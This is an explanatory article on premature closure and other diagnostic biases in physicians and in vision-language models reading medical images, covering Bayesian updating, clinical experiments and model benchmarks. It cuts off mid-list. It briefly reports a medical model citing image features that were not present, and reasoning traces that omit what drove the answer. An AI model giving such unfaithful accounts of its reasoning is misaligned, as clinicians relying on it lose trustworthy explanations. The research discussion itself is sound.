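# Premature closure and differential diagnosis in vision-language models

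## How a diagnosis is reached and what premature closure means

In medicine, premature closure is the error of accepting a diagnosis before the available or obtainable evidence justifies it. Mandell, in *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, counts it among the most common errors of reasoning and gives the example of a woman with a long history of migraine who comes in with a severe headache. The physician assumes it is another migraine, and so has little reason to order the scan that would reveal the actual cause, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding over the surface of the brain).

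Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Some of them now read chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin. When a VLM immediately names the wrong disease, the mistake resembles the one in the migraine case, but it may not be the same error. Much of the research on AI diagnosis uses models that read only text, and even the results on images are easy to overinterpret without some medical vocabulary and a rough idea of how a VLM gets from pixels to a diagnosis.

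### From a list of possibilities to a decision

A physician starts a diagnosis by listing the diseases that could explain a symptom, such as chest pain, in a patient of that age and sex. This list is the differential diagnosis. According to Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, each disease on it ideally has an estimated probability of being the right one, called the pre-test probability. The physician adjusts these probabilities using the patient's history and physical examination, then orders tests if doubt remains, particularly if the diseases still on the list are serious or their treatment is dangerous or costly.

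Physicians rarely do this with explicit numbers. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe a fast mode of reasoning, which matches the patient to remembered cases, and a slow one, which works through the possibilities deliberately. They cite a qualitative study in which emergency physicians formed most of their hypotheses without conscious effort, either before the evaluation began or within its first five minutes. Forming a hypothesis early is therefore normal, but it becomes a problem when the physician treats that hypothesis as settled.

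An ideal diagnostician would revise the list by Bayes' rule. For a disease D and a test result r:

P(D given r) = P(D) × P(r given D) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every disease on the list)

In words: multiply each disease's probability by how often that disease produces the result, then rescale so that the list adds up to one.

A patient has a cough and chest pain, and an X-ray shows an opacity, a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should. (All the figures for this patient are invented.) The possible diagnoses are pneumonia, with a probability of 0.60; a pulmonary infarct, meaning lung tissue that has died because a clot cut off its blood, with a probability of 0.25; and a tumour, with a probability of 0.15. A CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels of the lung, has a 0.90 probability of being positive if the patient has an infarct and 0.05 if the patient has either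 of the other conditions. If the scan is positive, multiplying each diagnosis's initial probability by its probability of a positive scan gives 0.225 for infarct, 0.03 for pneumonia and 0.0075 for tumour. Dividing 0.225 by the sum of the three, 0.2625, gives an updated probability of infarct of about 0.86. The physician could also order a white cell count, a cheap blood test. The probability of a raised count is 0.80 with pneumonia, 0.60 with an infarct and 0.50 with a tumour.

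| | Pneumonia | Infarct | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Angiogram positive | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Angiogram negative | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| White cell count raised | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| White cell count normal | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The tests differ in how much more probable their results are under one diagnosis than the other. A positive angiogram is 18 times as probable with an infarct as with pneumonia, whereas a raised white cell count is only 1.3 times as probable with pneumonia as with an infarct. The angiogram provides discriminating information, a result whose probability differs strongly between the diagnoses still being considered. The raised count mostly confirms what the physician already believed, but it feels like progress because the result was abnormal, agreed with the leading diagnosis, and made pneumonia more probable.

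(The arithmetic assumes that the patient has exactly one of the three diseases. Real patients are less tidy, and Mandell warns against insisting on a single cause: a breathless patient with chronic lung disease may be having a flare-up and a pulmonary embolism at once.)

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two probabilities of disease to determine when testing should end. Below the lower threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the physician should treat without further testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, which depend on the reliability and risk of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

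Mandell explains the simplest part of the calculation, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. If treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a harm R to one who does not, this threshold is R/(B + R). For clot-dissolving drugs in a suspected heart attack, Mandell assumes a 3% reduction in deaths and a 1% risk of fatal bleeding, so the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%.

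In the opacity example, suppose that anticoagulants help a patient with an infarct as much as they harm a patient without one, so that the treatment threshold is 0.50, and count that benefit as one unit. Without a scan, the physician would withhold the drugs, since the 0.25 probability of infarct is below the threshold. Scanning first and treating only after a positive result gains 0.25 × 0.90 from the infarcts detected and loses 0.75 × 0.05 from false alarms, a net gain of about 0.19. A second independent scan of the same quality would add only 0.05 after a positive result and nothing after a negative one. So if the radiation, delay and expense of each scan together do 0.10 units of harm, the physician should order only one. The white cell count would not help with this decision, because the probability of infarct would be 0.21 or 0.34 depending on the result, and both are below the threshold.

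Under this stopping rule, a physician stops when no further test is worth its cost, so stopping early can be correct. If the scan cost 0.30, a physician would be right to skip it, even if the patient later turned out to have an infarct. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) gives a common definition of premature closure, accepting a diagnosis before it "has been fully verified", which is too strict because a physician who treats an infarct at 0.86 has not fully verified it but has made no mistake. As Mandell concedes, nobody knows the numbers this precisely in practice, so the judgment that someone stopped too early usually rests on what other physicians would have ordered.

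### The same opacity, misread in five ways

Suppose the physician sees the opacity, hears the cough, writes "pneumonia" and prescribes antibiotics. Infarct stood at 0.25, the angiogram was worth its cost, and the physician never ordered it. This is premature closure. (Some researchers deny that it is a bias in its own right.)

Anchoring means giving an early piece of information or a first diagnosis more weight than later evidence warrants. It is clearest when contrary evidence arrives. In this case, the physician does order the angiogram, and it comes back positive. The probability of infarct should now be 0.86, but the physician decides that the scan must be faulty and keeps treating pneumonia. Mandell gives an example of how physicians explain away such evidence. A man with a history of alcoholic pancreatitis has stomach pain caused by a penetrating ulcer. His pancreatic enzymes are normal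 and he says he has not drunk for years, but the physician concludes that he is lying or that his pancreas has burned out.

In radiology, the early impression may come from the request form. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a CT request that reads "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease", which may lead the radiologist to discount cancer. The review classifies this as framing bias, which is closely related to anchoring. The example is relevant to VLMs because they also often receive an image together with someone's description of the patient.

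Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or accepting evidence that supports a favoured diagnosis and passing over evidence that does not. The physician who suspects pneumonia orders the white cell count rather than the angiogram, finds the count raised, and feels reassured. But the result increases the probability of pneumonia only from 0.60 to 0.68, and a positive angiogram would still increase the probability of infarct to about 0.83 (if the two results are independent within each disease).

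Availability bias distorts the differential diagnosis before any test. A physician who missed a pulmonary embolism last month readily thinks of that diagnosis, and gives infarct a probability of 0.60 when it should be 0.25. The error persists even if the physician updates correctly. If the other two diseases share the remaining 0.40 in their old proportions, a negative angiogram lowers the probability of infarct to 0.14, when it should be 0.03.

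Satisfaction of search, or "search satisficing", means missing a second abnormality or diagnosis because the search ended after the first. The radiologist reports the opacity, and may well be right that it is pneumonia, but overlooks a small nodule in the other lung that would have stood out on an otherwise clean film. Hartigan and colleagues mention the classic example, a missed second fracture on a hand X-ray.

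These errors can occur together. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. The study gives a plausible explanation. Recovering from a wrong first impression takes further evidence for and against it, but premature closure ends the search for that evidence too early, and confirmation bias directs the search toward the wrong evidence. A single wrong answer can therefore fit several labels, and an observer who sees only the answer cannot choose between them.

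### How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

Google's open model Gemma 3 is a useful example because Google built its medical model, MedGemma, on the same design. The software scales the picture to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. A neural network called an image encoder turns each of the 4,096 squares into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages these vectors over small blocks until 256 remain, and a linear projection converts each one to the length of the language model's word vectors. The picture and text then form one sequence. One variant in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) instead has no separate encoder and projects patches of raw pixels straight into the language model.

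Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes training the medical version's encoder further on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, so that it would distinguish subtle differences, and then training the language model further to fit the altered encoder. Its successor also takes CT scans. According to Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it reads at most 85 slices per query, which become 21,760 vectors. When a study contains more slices, the software samples them at equal distances and drops the rest. If a nodule appears only on dropped slices, the language model never receives it. The resulting miss would look like satisfaction of search, but its cause would be the sampling rather than how the model searches.

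The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, gives the standard account, in which the model predicts each token from the image, the prompt and all the tokens it has already produced. Once the model has written "pneumonia" in the first sentence, that word is part of the input for everything that follows. This could lead to something like anchoring, but it does not have to, because the image vectors also remain in the input and nothing in the design prevents the model from reversing itself in the next sentence.

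Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the text produced while working towards an answer. Gemma 4, for example, has a "thinking mode" that writes one before it responds. The model generates the trace as it does all its text, by predicting plausible next tokens, and the trace may leave out whatever determined the answer. This is true even when the trace considers pneumonia, infarct and tumour in turn and looks like a record of a differential diagnosis.

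Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, gave skin photographs to the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Shown a melanoma, the model diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer, and cited features that were not in the picture. When the researchers masked the lesion, the model gave the same wrong diagnosis and the same explanation, so the explanation cannot be an account of what it took from the image. Across 200 masked images, it failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma. This is one small model, and its explanations came with the diagnosis, whereas a thinking-mode trace comes before the diagnosis and may have more influence on it. The experiment shows that a model can give a fluent justification that does not depend on the evidence, but it does not measure how often this happens in the traces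 of larger models.

### Behaviour, process and cause

Suppose a VLM receives the X-ray with the opacity and answers "pneumonia" without requesting the angiogram, but the patient has an infarct. A natural description is that the model closed prematurely, as a physician might, and so got the case wrong. This description combines three claims that the literature often merges: that the model committed early, that it did so by a process like a physician's, and that committing early caused the error.

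Early commitment is a behaviour, so a transcript is enough to establish it. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* describes software that classed pathologists as anchoring if they entered a diagnosis before entering a finding, and as biased if they then kept the diagnosis although the findings they reported did not support it. The same rule would work on a model's transcript with almost no change, and it requires no assumptions about the model's internal processes.

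Process is much harder to establish, even in people. In satisfaction of search, for example, an observer who has found one abnormality misses a second. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review three explanations: observers stop looking too soon, the first find primes them to look for more of the same kind, or it uses up the attention and working memory they need to find the second. Each explanation has some experimental support, but none accounts for all the results.

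Total viewing time can be a misleading measure of whether people stop searching early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, describe an early study in which radiologists spent as long on chest films with an added abnormality as on films without one, but still missed more. This seemed to rule out early stopping. A later study of CT scans also found no difference in total time, but its readers, most of them trainees, had spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others. Hollingworth and colleagues' own experiment hid faint faces, some easy to spot and some hard, in photographs of forests. People missed the hard face more often when the picture also contained an easy one, and those who gave up soonest after the first find showed the largest effect. Working radiologists showed the effect too. This is good evidence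 that early stopping contributes to missed findings, though the link between quitting early and missing more is a correlation across people.

Researchers have also used reading time to measure premature closure. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) treated a shorter reading time per word after a misleading early clue as a direct sign of premature closure. They acknowledge that confirmation bias could also shorten reading time, if the students were reading on only to check what they already believed.

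None of these measures applies directly to a VLM. A radiologist's eyes move across the film and may stop. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 lets every image vector draw on every other, and the whole image stays available while the model writes. If the model fails to mention the second nodule, it has not stopped scanning as a radiologist might. Perhaps the averaging blurred the nodule, or perhaps the vectors held it but the language model didn't use it. To tell which, researchers have to trace how particular internal signals lead to particular words, as that paper does for a small Gemma model, or alter those signals and see how the answer changes.

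A model that commits early may be wrong for an unrelated reason, for instance because it has never learned that an infarct can look like pneumonia on an X-ray. It would then give the same wrong answer even if it had to wait. Giving it the angiogram result and seeing its accuracy rise would not show that early commitment caused the error, since that result would help any diagnostician, whether or not they had committed early. A cleaner test gives two copies of the model the same findings in the same order and requires only one of them to name a diagnosis after the X-ray. If that copy makes more errors at the end, early commitment is doing harm. If the two do equally badly, the errors have another cause, and a prompt that tells the model to keep an open mind will not fix them.

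## What experiments on physicians show about closing too early

Investigators who study real misdiagnoses often blame premature closure. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 errors involving internists from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Thirty-three of the patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the physicians when possible, and listed every factor that contributed to each error. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty knowledge was uncommon.

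Two surveys in Japan show how much counts of premature closure depend on the method. Both asked physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and explain it using the same list of ten biases. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, 2022), 58.5% of 130 physicians named premature closure. In *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room* (Kunitomo, Harada and Watari, 2022), 387 physicians most often named overconfidence (22.5%), and premature closure was not among the top four. Part of the gap comes from the number of biases counted per error. Watari's respondents blamed three on average, while the emergency-room percentages add up to about 100, as they would if each physician chose one.

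The labels also overlap. The emergency-room questionnaire defined anchoring as sticking to one's first idea without considering other possibilities, and premature closure as no longer thinking after making a diagnosis. A physician who assumed pneumonia and never thought of an infarct could tick either label. The list did not include lack of knowledge.

### Judging with the outcome known

In all these studies, the people assigning blame knew that the diagnosis had turned out wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters. They asked 37 physicians to review eight ambiguous case histories and identify the biases the treating physician had shown. Half the endings implied a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. The reviewers found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed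 wrong.

The reviewers also could not agree on which biases a case contained. Kappa ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited the reviewers from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were not careless or uninformed.

A newer experiment uses almost the same patient as the opacity example. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors marked the work of fictitious trainees in six cases. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism. The patient recovers in one version and deteriorates from an embolism in the other. Across the six cases, the supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25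 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on the outcome.

Another problem with case series like Graber's is that they collect only errors. They are useful for finding possible causes, but they cannot show that closing early made the diagnosis worse. Suppose physicians settle on the first plausible diagnosis in 60% of all their cases, and are right as often in those cases as when they keep looking. Reviewers who examined only the errors would still find early settling in 60% of them, and might well conclude that it was the main cause.

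### A misleading clue and faster reading

Researchers can avoid hindsight by fixing the correct diagnosis in advance and changing only what the physician sees. Al Essa and colleagues did this to compare two accounts of how misleading information causes errors. If it leads people to settle on a diagnosis early, they should read the rest of the case faster, whereas if it makes them weigh two competing diagnoses, they should read more slowly.

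Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. One case described a 45-year-old lawyer who drank heavily and had upper abdominal pain, an irregular liver, swollen ankles and abnormal liver tests. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis, but the case also contained a salient distracting finding, which is a conspicuous detail that points to a wrong diagnosis. The lawyer had had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which suggested that the cancer had returned.

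Each case came in three versions, with the distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or left out. Every student saw four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. Two judges scored each diagnosis as correct, half correct or wrong.

| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Rate of the distracting diagnosis | Reading time per word (seconds) |
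|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Only the early distracting finding significantly shortened reading time compared with cases that had none. It cut reading time by 11%, or about nine seconds on a case as long as the lawyer's. Students read both the history and the physical examination faster, but their reading time for the laboratory results did not change significantly. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as premature closure. They see closure not as a bias in itself but as a result of misleading information making students too confident in a wrong hypothesis.

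The instructions may have produced some of the effect. The researchers asked students to imagine a busy emergency room with very little time left, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". That comes close to asking for premature closure, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have amplified the results. The students also found the cases very hard, scoring only 0.27 even without a distracting finding. When the distracting finding came early, more than half of their answers were neither correct nor the distracting diagnosis.

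More seriously, accuracy did not differ significantly between the early and late conditions. Putting the distracting finding at the end raised the rate of the distracting diagnosis by 17 percentage points, with no significant change in reading time. Moving it to the beginning added only another 3 points, which could be chance. So most of the finding's effect didn't depend on faster reading. An early distracting finding was associated with both faster reading and more errors, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the faster reading caused the errors.

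The other possible explanation Al Essa and colleagues give is confirmation bias, which does not necessarily shorten reading time. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, people with this bias may scrutinise contrary evidence more closely or dismiss it entirely, so they could read a contrary finding more slowly or more quickly than an unbiased person.

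Qualified doctors behaved differently in an earlier experiment with the same design. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed simple and complex cases. On the complex cases, their accuracy was 0.43 without a distracting finding, 0.36 when it came at the end and 0.18 when it came at the beginning. The difference between early and late was significant. Yet the distracting findings made the residents take longer, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error* (2014), a newsletter that summarised the study. If faster reading is the sign of premature closure, these residents did not show it, although the early finding misled them badly. They may have known enough to notice that something did not fit, or the students may have hurried because of their instructions, but neither experiment can settle this.

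### Would an ideal reasoner be misled too?

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the students' experiment, raises the more basic objection that the students, unlike the researchers, do not know the distracting finding is irrelevant. To them it is one more fact about the patient, and a rational diagnostician should change their probabilities in response to a new fact.

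The objection is easiest to follow with numbers. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, describe one of the residents' cases, a patient with stomach cancer. The distracting finding was that the patient smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggested a peptic ulcer. Suppose that the complaint alone makes cancer twice as probable as an ulcer, so the odds are 2 to 1. (These figures are invented.) The laboratory results are three times as probable with cancer, and the distracting finding is eight times as probable with an ulcer. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each of these factors:

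Without the distracting finding: 2 × 3 = 6, or 6 to 1 in favour of cancer

With the distracting finding: 2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.75, or 4 to 3 in favour of an ulcer

A perfect reasoner would answer "ulcer" in the second version, and the judges would mark that answer wrong. The order of the findings would make no difference, because 2 ÷ 8 × 3 is also 0.75. Norman reports confirming this prediction by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case, but the commentary gives no figures and the check covers only one of the twelve cases.

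A shift towards the distracting diagnosis shows bias only if students moved further than the evidence in the case justified. Judging that requires knowing how probable each diagnosis was given everything in the case, and Al Essa and colleagues did not estimate these probabilities.

But other results are hard to reconcile with an ideal reasoner. One is the residents' drop from 0.36 to 0.18 when the same distracting finding moved from the end of a complex case to the beginning. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added findings that were typical of a disease but did not help distinguish it from the alternatives. Such a finding should not change the odds of the disease, yet among 55 residents it nearly tripled the odds of diagnosing it (an odds ratio of 2.83). Norman's objection applies less to this design than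 to the distracting-finding experiments, because the correct shift is known to be zero.

Norman's model doesn't account for the reading-time result, because a Bayesian program that receives the whole case at once can't cut its reading short. The students handled later information differently after an early misleading clue. That could still be rational if reading takes effort, since someone who is already confident has less to gain from continuing. But in this experiment, faster reading saved only about nine seconds on a case like the lawyer's, and students who saw the misleading clue early gave the distracting diagnosis a third of the time.

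### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

Some physicians resist misleading information better than others, and Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, investigated whether those physicians know more about the diseases involved. Sixty-two internal medicine residents in Rotterdam first judged whether suggested diagnoses fitted a set of cases. The set included inflammatory bowel disease for some residents and different diseases for the others. All of them then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled diseases the resident had just seen but had another cause, such as coeliac disease. The other four resembled diseases only the other group had seen.

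Afterwards the residents took a knowledge test. For each disease, they saw 24 findings, one at a time, and had at most two seconds to decide whether the finding was associated with the disease. The researchers scored only the discriminating features, those that distinguish the disease from similar ones, and divided the residents into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

On the four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen, the higher-scoring residents wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease an average of 0.35 times, and the lower-scoring residents 0.97 times. On the other four cases, the averages did not differ significantly (0.52 and 0.61). The two groups had practised for about the same number of years and spent almost the same time on each case, so the better-informed residents were not simply more senior or more careful. Both groups took slightly longer over the cases that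 resembled an earlier disease, but the extra time did not keep the lower-scoring residents from making the error.

This is good evidence that knowing the discriminating features is associated with resistance to bias, but it doesn't show that the knowledge causes the resistance. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and the residents took the test after diagnosing the cases, which may have affected their scores. The experiment also tested availability bias rather than premature closure, and the bias was weak. Across all the residents, having just seen a similar disease did not significantly increase errors, and even in the lower-scoring half the increase was only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

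The result is part of a long dispute about why physicians make diagnostic errors. Some studies point away from missing knowledge, such as that of Graber and colleagues, who attributed only about 3% of their cases to it, according to Mamede and colleagues. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that errors come from lack of access to the right knowledge, not from faulty processing.

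Medical records are poor evidence of whether a physician lacked knowledge or closed too early. A physician who has never learned that an infarct can look like pneumonia has no reason to order an angiogram, and the record looks the same as if the physician had known but stopped thinking. *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, which had more detailed information about its participants' reasoning, found far more knowledge gaps than Graber's study did. Students know less than internists, but the result also suggests that Graber's method may have missed knowledge gaps and counted them as premature closure.

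*Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that accurate diagnosis depends on more than knowledge. In the study, 25 medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty physicians worked through four complex cases. The first four rounds of information pointed to a narrowing range of diagnoses, and information from the fifth round onward contradicted those diagnoses. The faculty physicians were not significantly more accurate than the students. At every level of training, participants who diagnosed accurately listed more possible diagnoses, asked for more rounds of information and were more willing to change their minds.

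These findings conflict with Mamede's less than they seem to. Faculty physicians surely know more medicine than students, but they may not know the particular features that separated the diseases in these four cases. Participants who did know them would also have had a reason to list another disease and ask for more information. People who asked for more rounds received more evidence, which alone could have made them more accurate. Mamede and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge and biased reasoning work together, and this seems the most plausible reading. A misleading clue suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the physician needs specific knowledge to see what is wrong with it. This matters when choosing a remedy, because reminding physicians to consider alternatives does not teach them facts they never learned.

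One way to separate the two causes is to give someone who stopped early the evidence they missed. If they still choose the wrong diagnosis, stopping early was not the only problem. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) applies this test to text-only models that had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early. After the models received further evidence that annotators considered sufficient, their leading diagnosis became correct in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model.

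### What would correspond to reading time in a model

Schmidt and colleagues gave the residents' cases to ChatGPT, using it as a text-only model. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 0.58 without a distracting finding, 0.25 when one appeared early and 0.34 when it appeared late. The residents scored 0.54, 0.39 and 0.44 in the same conditions, averaged over simple and complex cases. In separate experiments on availability bias, seeing a similar patient beforehand misled the residents but had no effect on GPT-4. This fits Norman's argument quite well, since GPT-4 responded to facts about the patient but not to the irrelevant earlier case. The gap between its early and late scores is harder to explain this way. However, the prompt asked for a diagnosis without any explanation, so the experiment recorded nothing comparable to the students' reading time.

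The computation a model uses to read a case depends mainly on the length of the text and the number of image vectors, so a misleading first sentence does not make it read the rest faster. Its reasoning trace, however, can be longer or shorter. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the length of text-only models' traces with the time people took on the same problems, and finds that the two rise together even after adjusting for problem length. This makes tokens written per word of case text a reasonable counterpart to seconds per word.

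However, trace length is a crude measure. In the multimodal experiments of *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), larger VLMs wrote shorter answers than smaller ones on questions of the same difficulty, so a short trace doesn't necessarily indicate a hasty diagnosis. Researchers have to compare traces from the same model on different versions of a case. They could instead record when the model commits to an answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), text-only models answered immediately 75% of the time when laboratory results came early, and far less often when the same results came later. But an early answer may be justified if the laboratory result is decisive.

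A better measurement would track how much each new finding changes the model's probabilities. If the two findings in the stomach cancer example are independent within each disease, the laboratory results should triple the odds of cancer whether or not the distracting finding came first. They should raise the odds from 2:1 to 6:1 without it, and from 1:4 to 3:4 with it. A researcher could estimate these odds by sampling the model's diagnosis many times before and after it is given the laboratory results. For a VLM, the later finding could be an endoscopy image.

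Suppose later evidence triples the odds without the distracting finding but raises them by only half when that finding comes first. The model is then giving the later evidence too little weight, which Norman's ideal reasoner would never do. The parallel with the students is close if the model's trace also gets shorter. If the trace gets shorter but the odds still triple, the model has written less without neglecting the evidence.

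## How many diagnoses and findings the models consider

A model can use later evidence to support a diagnosis only if it has listed that diagnosis. If a model shown a lung opacity never lists an infarct, it has no reason to request an angiogram. A model can also list the right diagnoses but report only some of the findings in the image, such as pneumonia but not a nodule in the other lung. Researchers have reported both failures, but in several of their tests, a model that had considered everything would have gotten much the same result because of how it was prompted or scored.

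### Good final diagnoses, poor lists

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in steps, with select-all-that-apply questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, plus a mixed group of other questions. Medical students scored the models' free-text answers against the manual's key, giving full credit only if an answer included every correct option and no incorrect one.

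The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often fell short of a fully correct answer on more than 80% of questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

These failure rates can't show whether that is true, because a model fails a question if it either leaves out one correct disease or lists them all and adds an extra one. The study also included no physicians, so nobody knows how often they would have matched the manual's key exactly.

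Long lists are also harder to get completely right. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get every option right on 61% of three-option questions (0.85³) but on only 20% of ten-option questions, a failure rate of 0.80, although it is no worse at judging any single disease. In Rao and colleagues' regression, where accuracy evidently includes partial credit, accuracy was only about 0.21 lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, a much milder weakness than a failure rate above 0.80 suggests.

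To sum up a model's performance in one number, Rao and colleagues introduce the PrIME-LLM score. They plot the accuracies in the five domains on five evenly spaced axes, join the points into a polygon, and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the plot, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.8 in every domain therefore scores 0.64. The 21 models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, while their overall accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Multiplying accuracies together widens the range by itself, since squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). This weakens the case for Rao and colleagues' interpretation that the wider spread is a sign the score picks up imbalances that plain accuracy hides.

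The score doesn't even reliably penalise a weak differential. With the domains in the order Rao and colleagues list them, a model with 0.4 on differential diagnosis, 0.8 on tests, 1.0 on final diagnosis, 1.0 on treatment and 0.8 on the rest would score 0.648 overall. That is slightly more than the model with 0.8 in every domain. So the failure rates, despite their problems, are the more useful result here.

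Most of the material was text. Some questions came with chest X-rays, CT scans or electrocardiograms, and Rao and colleagues scored the questions that required reading an image only for models that accept images. Of the 18 multimodal models, seven were significantly more accurate on questions with images, and the others showed no significant difference. The questions with images were different from those without, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the models read images. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, and the newest models they tested date from late 2025.

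Another text-only study, by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), had conflicting results. According to epocrates, physicians rated differential diagnoses for 76 emergency patients without knowing who had written them. The raters judged the model's lists as good as or better than those of attending physicians at every stage. At triage, the model identified a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. The model's advantage was greatest when the least information was available, which is when Rao and colleagues think models are weakest.

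The two results are compatible, because a list can contain the patient's disease and still differ from a textbook's list. For the patient, including the disease matters more than matching the textbook. But a list that leaves out a dangerous alternative is still a problem, and neither result measures how often that happens.

A more direct way to measure narrowness is to count how many kinds of disease a list covers. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* did this in 2024 using the chapters of the International Classification of Diseases, which mostly correspond to body systems. For Claude 2, a text-only model, an average of 2.7 diagnoses per case shared a chapter with each other, but only 1.4 were in the chapter of the true diagnosis. Such a list contains several diagnoses, but they are closely related. Claude 2 is now very old and its figures can't be assumed to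 hold for current models, but the same measure would still be useful for them.

### Prompts that ask for one answer

A model may also give only one diagnosis because it was asked for only one. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, without any patient history. The prompt required "the single most specific final diagnosis" on one line, with no explanation or statement of uncertainty.

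On Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model tested, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with its high-thinking setting.

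The team has since released a second version with 200 cases, which also takes the model's stated confidence into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy.

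The first version is still of interest because Datta and colleagues read the models' reasoning traces and named the biases they saw, using examples from GPT-5:

- Anchoring: the model took a deformed thigh bone for a dislocated hip, briefly noted features of the correct diagnosis, and went back to its first idea.
- Availability bias: it diagnosed several rare chest conditions as pneumonia or pulmonary embolism, which Datta and colleagues attribute to the many examples of these in public datasets.
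- Framing: it found two abnormal joins between bones of the foot and reported only one.

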